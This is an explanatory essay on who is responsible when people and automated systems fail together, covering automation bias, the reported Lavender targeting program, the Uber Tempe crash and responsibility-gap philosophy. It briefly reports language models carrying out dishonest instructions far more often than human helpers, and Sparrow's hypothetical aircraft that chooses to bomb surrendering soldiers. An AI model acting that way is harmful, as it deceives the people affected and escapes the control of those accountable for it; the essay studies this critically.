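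Sterz and colleagues describe a related method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the machine proceeds; otherwise, a person chooses from it. People who chose this way were more accurate on certain tasks.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of a system's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Training people on the system's actual errors is more promising, since it can make them better at spotting such errors later.

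An organisation can check whether any of this is working by mixing outputs it knows to be wrong with the real ones and counting how many the reviewer catches. It removes the rest before they do harm. If it plants 50 and she catches 25, her true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 36% and 64%. Green wanted agencies to have this sort of evidence, though the test covers only errors that someone thought to plant. The planted cases may also keep her alert, because adding 50 to the 1,000 real outputs raises the share that are wrong from one in 50 to about one in 15.

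Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The reviewer in the rare-error example changes 39 of 1,000 outputs, which looks like active supervision, but only 10 of those changes are right. A colleague who made only those 10 would have a rate of 1% and might look idle. The organisation can't learn much from the rate until someone rechecks a sample of both the changed and the unchanged outputs. If the rate falls month after month while the machine and its cases stay the same, the organisation has reason to recheck sooner.

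## Who answers for an attack when software helps to choose the target?

People make many of the choices behind a military attack long before an officer approves it. A government or a senior commander decides what kinds of target the force may attack. Analysts and engineers decide which data count as signs of such a target and how close the match has to be. These earlier choices may leave the officer little to decide when a name appears on the screen.

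### The targeting chain

Armed forces divide up the work differently, but a chain in which software recommends targets usually contains these human decision points:

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Government, senior commanders | When soldiers may use force, and how much civilian harm they may accept |
| Kinds of target | Senior commanders, with lawyers | Whether soldiers may bomb any enemy fighter at home, or only leaders |
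| Data | Engineers, intelligence staff | What the software treats as a sign of a legitimate target |
| Cut-off | Intelligence commanders | How many targets the software recommends, and how many of them are mistakes |
| Approval | Commander or targeting officer | Whether this attack goes ahead, and with which weapon |
| Abort | Operator, pilot or commander | Whether to stop an approved attack, for example because children have appeared |
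| Review afterwards | Commanders, investigators | Whether anyone discovers a mistake and corrects the earlier choices |

A person can have a lot of control without making the last decision. For example, a warship's captain might switch on a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. She limits it to objects that approach faster than any airliner, checks that no friendly aircraft will cross the area, leaves the gun on for one hour and posts a sailor who can switch it off. Nobody approves the individual shots, but she has decided almost everything about what the gun can hit. An officer who approves bombings from a list, one every 20 seconds, takes part in every attack but may have almost no say in what is hit. In Baum and Laux's terms, the officer is still "in the loop", while the captain is only "on the loop".

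Scholars disagree about whether early control like the captain's is enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes both sides. Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they send out an autonomous weapon. Peter Asaro and others insist that a person must decide to start each attack, close to the time it happens.

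Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't have to be close in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures will be enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who listed six things a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law of war in that place and whether the enemy could take it over. A general may be unable to assess all six even if a procedure requires her to.

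### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from this debate. Article 36, a British campaign group, used it in 2013. The group's principle was that people, rather than computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars adopted the phrase without a detailed account of what it required. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present and helps to cause the attack, but hardly anyone would call that meaningful control.

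Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, adapted from philosophical work on free will. The first, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. To test for it, one asks what would have happened if the facts had been different, for example whether the system would have registered children at the target and whether the attack would then have changed.

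Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs illustrates a failure of tracking. It did well because it had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of its example photographs of wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. High accuracy on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence of tracking.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition fails if programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

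A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a commander seeking a military advantage knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control. The attack is unlawful, and she is clearly to blame for it.

### The reporting on Lavender

Much of the public worry about AI in war concerns weapons that attack by themselves, as Fortune (2024) observed in an article about a rather different system. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, described a program that the Israeli army had built to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. By their account, the process worked like this:

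1. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as someone it could bomb at home. Previously it had done this only to senior commanders.
2. Engineers trained Lavender on data about known militants. One source who had worked with them said that the data also covered employees of a Hamas-run ministry, including civil defence workers.
3. The software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set the cut-off and sometimes lowered it when they ran short of targets. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.
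4. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists.
5. For a junior suspect, an officer checked only that the target was a man, because the army believed that the military wings had no women. One officer said this took about 20 seconds.
6. Other software alerted officers when the suspect was at home. Commanders had fixed in advance how many civilians a strike on a junior suspect could kill, up to 15 according to one source and up to 20 according to another.

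The 20-second check made the scale possible. At that speed, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of full-time work. At ten minutes per name, the same list would take about three years.

The check also missed the most common error. One officer said most mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man, who then passed the check because he was also male.

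The 90% figure means that one marked person in ten had no such affiliation, and it covers only people above the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample. A lower cut-off adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, so the share of errors would probably rise. The same officer said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

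The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this. In a reply to the Guardian, which had received the same accounts, the IDF wrote that the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It wrote that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike rather than by category.

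The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the army mainly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The army's denial that it uses prediction is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. In a 2023 lecture, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a program that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", though he stressed that people made the final decisions.

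The officers' accounts are not fully consistent either. One said that the mass bombing of junior suspects happened only in the first week or two of the war, but others said that general approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. It is therefore uncertain how many deaths resulted from Lavender's recommendations.

### Testing the two conditions

If the officers' account is right, the process did badly at tracking the reasons that matter in the law of war. That law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, but when a phone changed hands, the software could go on marking whoever held it, much as the image classifier went on detecting snow. The law also prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with that attack's military advantage, but a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths is the same for a useful target and a nearly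 worthless one.

Commanders could also have set a different limit. Peter Gersten, a US general in the campaign against ISIS, said that the limit for a low-level commander there was typically zero. He needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

Yet the process did respond to some human reasons. When superiors demanded more targets, officers lowered the cut-off and got more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a system should track, because they regard that as a separate moral question. The reported process fails their test if the reasons behind the law count, but it may pass if the commanders' own reasons do. In that case, the commanders were in control of a practice that was probably unlawful. People could therefore agree on every fact about Lavender and still disagree about whether it was under meaningful human control.

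Tracing gives a clearer result. Whoever approved general use after the sample check knew the approximate error rate and what the lists were for, so they may well meet the condition. But it is unclear whether they also knew about the civil defence workers in the training data.

Further down the chain of command, one officer added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The decision seemed serious to him only in retrospect. He was in a position to understand his responsibility, so he probably met the condition as written, but that did not stop him from adding them.

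By the army's account, an analyst studies each person and a commander weighs each strike, which would make both conditions much easier to meet. Logs of how long analysts had each file open, and what they looked at, could be strong evidence of which account is closer to the truth.

### State, commander, operator and developer

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if soldiers disobey their orders, and it owes reparation for violations. A failure to take feasible steps to verify the target can be enough to establish a violation, and a claimant doesn't have to show which officer or program made the mistake. But such claims are hard to bring, because foreign courts generally have to grant a state immunity for what its forces did in an armed conflict.

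A commander who orders an unlawful attack is liable for that order. Command responsibility also makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by people under their effective control if the commander knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A report that a target list was full of errors, or repeated complaints about wrong strikes, could help show that the commander had reason to know.

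The doctrine fits software badly, because a program cannot commit a crime. If it marks a civilian as a militant and an officer relies on it in good faith, perhaps no subordinate has committed a crime that the commander could answer for. A prosecutor would then have to examine the commander's own decision to rely on the program. Someone who approves thousands of attacks with a known error rate of 10% can be practically certain that some will hit the wrong people, but cannot say which ones. The manufacturer in Hilbert's comparison with dice is in the same position.

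Lawyers could argue over whether that knowledge is enough for a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court refers to intentional attacks. No treaty sets an acceptable rate of error.

Operators are liable for their own crimes, and a superior's order is no excuse if it was manifestly unlawful. But an operator who has only 20 seconds and a man's voice to go on has little chance of learning that the target is a civilian, and automation bias may make him too sure of the software's choice. The less he knows, the weaker the criminal case against him. If commanders know as little, the situation starts to resemble the one Robert Sparrow feared with autonomous weapons, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a death.

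Lavender's developers worked for the army, so the state is responsible for their conduct too. An outside company is harder to hold responsible. Its engineers do not command soldiers, so command responsibility rarely applies to them. To convict them of assisting a crime, a prosecutor would normally have to show that they knew about it, though they may have written the code years earlier and for many purposes. In the United States, a military contractor also has a defence against claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Military secrecy can also keep evidence from claimants.

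The US government is also reducing developers' control over how the military uses their products. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that a June presidential memorandum bars companies from disabling models the military has already deployed.

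A developer that cannot limit a model's uses or switch it off has little control over a particular strike. But it still controls how it tests the model and what it tells the buyer about known weaknesses. Commanders need that information to meet the tracing condition.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also requires realistic testing and training. The word "appropriate" sensibly lets the department treat the captain's gun differently from a bombing campaign, but it sets no minimum level of judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguity of the 2012 version.

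The sentence is about design, so a weapon could comply even if its operators never used the judgement it allowed them. A separate provision requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that only recommends targets, as Lavender reportedly did, would probably fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, favours treating the whole software-run chain from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

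The June memorandum also ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest published.

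Allied governments use similarly flexible language. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the British standard is "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

A government can change its own policy at any time, which is one reason many countries want a treaty. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that around 100 countries supported legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Before a UN weapons conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules against machines that kill without human control or accountability. The conference met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus,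 so any one of them could block the plan.

On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

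Even a binding agreement might not cover the process that the Israeli officers described, since a person approved each target. Its coverage would depend on how the drafters define human control. If any approval counts, a 20-second check that the target is a man would qualify as human control.

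## Who gets blamed when a person and an automated system fail together?

Unlike an officer who has 20 seconds to decide on each target, the safety driver in a self-driving test car may have nothing to do for an hour and then have a few seconds to prevent a death. If the driver and the software both fail, someone has to decide how to divide the blame. The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

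### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

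| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | The software reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | 45 | It classed her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 | It saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
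| 1.2 | 43 | It recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | It sounded an alarm and began to plan a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez turned the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been. Although she was walking steadily across the road, the software kept treating her as a new object and predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. Its designers had not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian might be trying to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for this.

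Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. Vasquez, the safety driver, got no warning when the delay began. After it ended, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. The design relied on her to reduce the severity of a collision that couldn't be prevented, but the car warned her a fifth of a second before impact.

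The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two radar systems used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result, but a British laboratory that re-enacted the crash with the same car model and a dummy found that the car either stopped in time or slowed down a great deal. By December 2018 Uber had resolved these conflicts and had both systems working together.

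### What the driver and the company did

A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. One of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme for the whole trip.

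She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no input from her at the time. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said instead that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a second phone. Either way, she was not watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

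Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then moved the note-taking to a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to notice if she looked at something else.

Every Uber car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the reviews they did carry out caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone ban. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It therefore knew about the problem before the crash, and it had just removed the person best placed to prevent it. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

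She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Repeated trips like these produce the learned carelessness that Sterz and colleagues describe, and the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of it. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager to plan for this. Its head of operations also had that duty but had no experience in safety management.

Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without submitting an application or a safety plan, as long as they kept a person in the car. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in the state as Uber had.

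### Who was charged and who could have prevented it

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause". It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because of the drugs in her blood. The agency does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Still, a reader could easily assume that the causes are ranked by blame.

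Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Newsday reports that the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. By then Uber no longer had a self-driving business. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) notes that it had announced the sale of the division for $4 billion in 2020.

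| Who | What could have prevented the death | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watching the road | Guilty plea, three years' probation |
| Uber's engineers | Keeping Volvo's brakes on, or planning for people who cross away from crosswalks | No charges |
| Uber's managers | Keeping the second person in the car, or reviewing the recordings | No charges; the company settled with the family |
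| Arizona | Requiring a safety plan before tests | None |
| Herzberg | Using the crosswalk 380 feet away | |

The evidence is strong for the rows on Vasquez's attention and Volvo's brakes, and both factors probably pass the but-for test. The row on a second person in the car is less certain, because that person might also have been looking at a phone.

The case for charging Vasquez is that she knew the rule about phones, could have followed it, and had not been ordered to break it. The objection is that she was the only one charged. Uber's managers had months to consider a danger they already knew about, and their decisions affected every car in the fleet. A prosecutor would have found it harder to prove a guilty state of mind in any one manager, because the relevant knowledge and decisions were spread over several departments. A criminal court may therefore be a poor place to divide responsibility,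 but that difficulty doesn't reduce the managers' share.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control. The operator then shields the reputation of the technology and its designers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This can happen without anyone intending it.

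One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. A misleading reading led operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error.

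The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

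Elish points out that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this result. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, officially only the pilot can have failed.

Elish claims that blame lands on the operator, and that the operator had too little control to deserve so much of it. Evidence against either part would count against the claim in a given case. She offers a counterexample to the first part, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A software error was responsible, and newspapers blamed the computer. She suggests that blame did not fall on the technicians because they had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, the machine had failed to work as designed, and months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the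 public heard of the accidents. She expects crumple zones to form most easily just after a highly publicised accident.

She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they show that this can happen but not how often. A fair test would use many accidents, have experts who don't know whom the public blamed rate how much control each person had, and compare those ratings with the blame each person received.

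Tempe fits the first part well. Within days, the chief of police said that Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of charging the driver. Blame also stayed with her longer than Elish's remark about the immediate aftermath would suggest. Nearly four years after the NTSB published its criticism of Uber, Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death* presented her guilty plea as establishing that the human was to blame.

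The second part fits less well. Elish wrote before the final report, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at a phone or at the car's tablet. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with bad information, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and chose not to look at it. Her control was limited in a weaker sense, because few people could stay alert for long in the job Uber had designed, and Uber had removed supports that might have helped. She deserved some of the blame, but she also took the legal consequences for others who shared it.

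### Experiments on shared failure

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, used invented crashes to compare how people blame humans and machines in the same role, which a single real case doesn't allow. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. The car killed a pedestrian. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both had, they gave the machine less of the blame. The Tempe crash had this structure, with software as the main driver, Vasquez as the second, and mistakes by both. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too mildly to faults in automated cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries could therefore be a mistake.

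Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar effect in office work. In four studies, 1,801 online participants read about a person who worked at a lender with one teammate, either an AI system or a human colleague. The team had made a harmful mistake with loans, and the story didn't show which of the two had caused it. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the person and none on the teammate.

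| Study and mistake | Who the person was | Paired with AI | Paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: falsified finances | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: discrimination | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4: discrimination | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |

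(For falsified finances, the paper's summary table gives 65.6, but its other statistics fit 64.6.)

The person's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI partner in every comparison, and whether the mistake was serious or minor made no clear difference. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people seeing an AI system as less autonomous, or less free to choose, than a colleague. In the second study, ratings of autonomy accounted statistically for about 44% of the difference. But participants gave those ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. Participants' views of how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect.

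The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the first study, participants still gave an AI partner slightly more than half of the responsibility, about 52 points, compared with about 59 for a human colleague. They may simply have found it more natural to blame a person than a machine. Participants could also divide responsibility only between themselves and their partner, and could not blame the lender or the company that built the AI. The studies therefore can't show whether the employee takes blame that belongs to the maker, as a moral crumple zone would require.

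### When the person overrules the machine

In the loan studies nobody knew who had made the mistake. A radiologist who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong leaves no such doubt. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. These are the approximate shares who decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care:

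| What the jurors heard about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

When a radiologist made a mistake, an AI system that made the same mistake gave her little or no protection from being found liable, compared with having no AI. If the AI had been right, jurors were considerably more likely to find against her. A radiologist who knew this would have a reason to agree with the AI even against her own judgement, which defeats the purpose of human review. The study covers only cases in which the radiologist was wrong, because patients don't sue over an AI warning that a doctor rightly ignored. A lawyer can partly correct for this by telling jurors how often the AI raises false alarms. Fewer jurors who learned this found against the radiologist, at least in the version of the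 study about a brain bleed.

### Delegating the dishonest part

These studies measure how people judge a failure afterwards. People may feel less responsible beforehand, while deciding what to ask a machine to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies. In many of them, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning more money for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

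Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. With explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", about three-quarters stayed honest. About half did when they trained the machine by choosing example data. When they only had to set a goal on a slider between accuracy and profit, no more than about 16% asked for full accuracy. A person can move a slider towards profit without thinking about how the machine will increase it, but writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" is plainly telling the machine to lie.

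The machines also removed a safeguard, because language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human helpers did, many of whom refused even though refusing cost them money. Köbis and colleagues did not ask who deserved the blame, so their results don't contradict the studies in which observers blame the person. Together, the two sets of findings suggest that people feel freer to cheat through a machine than observers would later judge them to have been.

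### Why the studies disagree

Other research finds that people blame the machine. Nyilasy and colleagues cite several such studies, including work in which people blamed an AI system more than a person for the same error. In Carro and Lagnado's hacking experiment, participants rated the AI's causal role higher than the user's. Some of the disagreement comes from the scenarios the researchers used.

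The AI in the hacking story acted last and chose the crime on its own, while the user had only set a goal. The radiologist acted last and had the AI's correct answer available. In both cases, the larger share of the blame went to whoever took the final step and could have acted differently. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the crashes Awad and colleagues studied, the machine was blamed less when both drivers had made mistakes, even if it was the second driver and had the last chance to prevent the death.

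Responsibility ratings also depend on who is answering. In the fourth loan study, participants gave another employee who worked with an AI about 64 points for responsibility, but gave themselves 56 in the same position. A company that asks its reviewers how responsible they feel will probably get a lower figure than one that asks customers how responsible the reviewers are.

How the question is asked may affect blame as much as anything else. On a single scale, respondents must divide 100 points between a person and an AI, while separate scales let them rate both high, as they did in the hacking study. Jurors in a real trial may also be able to blame the maker, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when it divided fault between a Tesla driver and the company. People who hear only about a driver, a phone and a car cannot blame the manager who removed the second person from the car.

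## Can it happen that nobody is responsible?

Experiments and trials show whom people blame after a failure, but those blamed may not deserve it. Some philosophers argue that machines create responsibility gaps, in which nobody deserves the blame. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004).

### Control and foresight

Matthias begins with the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine, which assigns it to whoever had control. The operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

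He argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings.
3. Its makers therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation. Its operators often can't either, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
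4. It would be unjust to blame any of them for some of the things it does.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this wait. The mistake is also not an ordinary defect, since the system can only learn by trying things that may fail.

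Many current AI systems do not fit the second step. A developer often trains a model and stops changing it before releasing it, so engineers can test the same model that customers will use. The third step still holds in a weaker form, because nobody can test every possible input.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point. Much of the later argument is about whether it is separate.

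### Weapons that choose

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, so Sparrow looks for someone to charge when the aircraft does it.

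The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a truly autonomous system can make choices they never intended. The commander accepted a risk by sending it. Sparrow thinks this differs from the risk an artillery officer accepts when shells may land off target, because the commander's orders no longer determine what a weapon does once it really selects its own targets. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally serious. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to deserve punishment.

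Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. He accepts that a commander is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, as with artillery. He sees a gap in responsibility only if the machine chooses in some stronger sense, which he admits he cannot fully explain. The reported use of Lavender doesn't meet that description, since officers set the cut-off and approved the targets. But he also asks whether a pilot who relies on a computer's wrong identification of a target can fairly take the blame, and that question applies to an officer with 20 seconds per name.

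Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an automated weapon does. This would give the victims' families somebody to question. Whether it would be fair depends on what the person could do before accepting. A general who can refuse to deploy the weapon has much more of a real choice than an officer who would lose her job for refusing.

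### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher cites psychological research suggesting that people who suffer harm look for a culprit and want a punishment in proportion to the culprit's fault. He argues that as robots do more, they will cause more harm, but a robot cannot deserve punishment, and often its makers will not deserve it either. People will then want to punish someone when there is nobody they can justly punish.

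He requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence for punishment, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. He also expects the makers' share of blame to be small, because large teams build such robots and no individual controls the finished product.

A strict believer in deserved punishment could answer that there is no gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries that people whose wish to punish goes unsatisfied may, for example, punish the wrong person or lose faith in the courts. He also suggests that manufacturers might be tempted to make robots more humanlike to draw blame away from themselves, since people in one experiment held robots more responsible the more human they looked.

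### Is it careless to release an unpredictable machine?

The most direct reply to Matthias is that the makers chose to release something they could not predict. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who releases an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify its risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it did, but she is plainly to blame because she should have tried to identify the risks. She would also be to blame if she had known of a high risk and ignored it. A responsibility gap can therefore open only when everyone involved took reasonable care.

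Königs then asks defenders of the gap to name something that would be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one. He thinks nobody has done so.

The answer may depend on what careful work can discover. Suppose two manufacturers each test a vehicle for a year and miss a dangerous fault. The first was careless, because the fault is in a conventional brake and any competent test would have found it. In the second vehicle, the fault appears only when the driving software meets an odd combination of traffic and light. Its manufacturer was not careless, because no reasonable set of tests would have included that combination.

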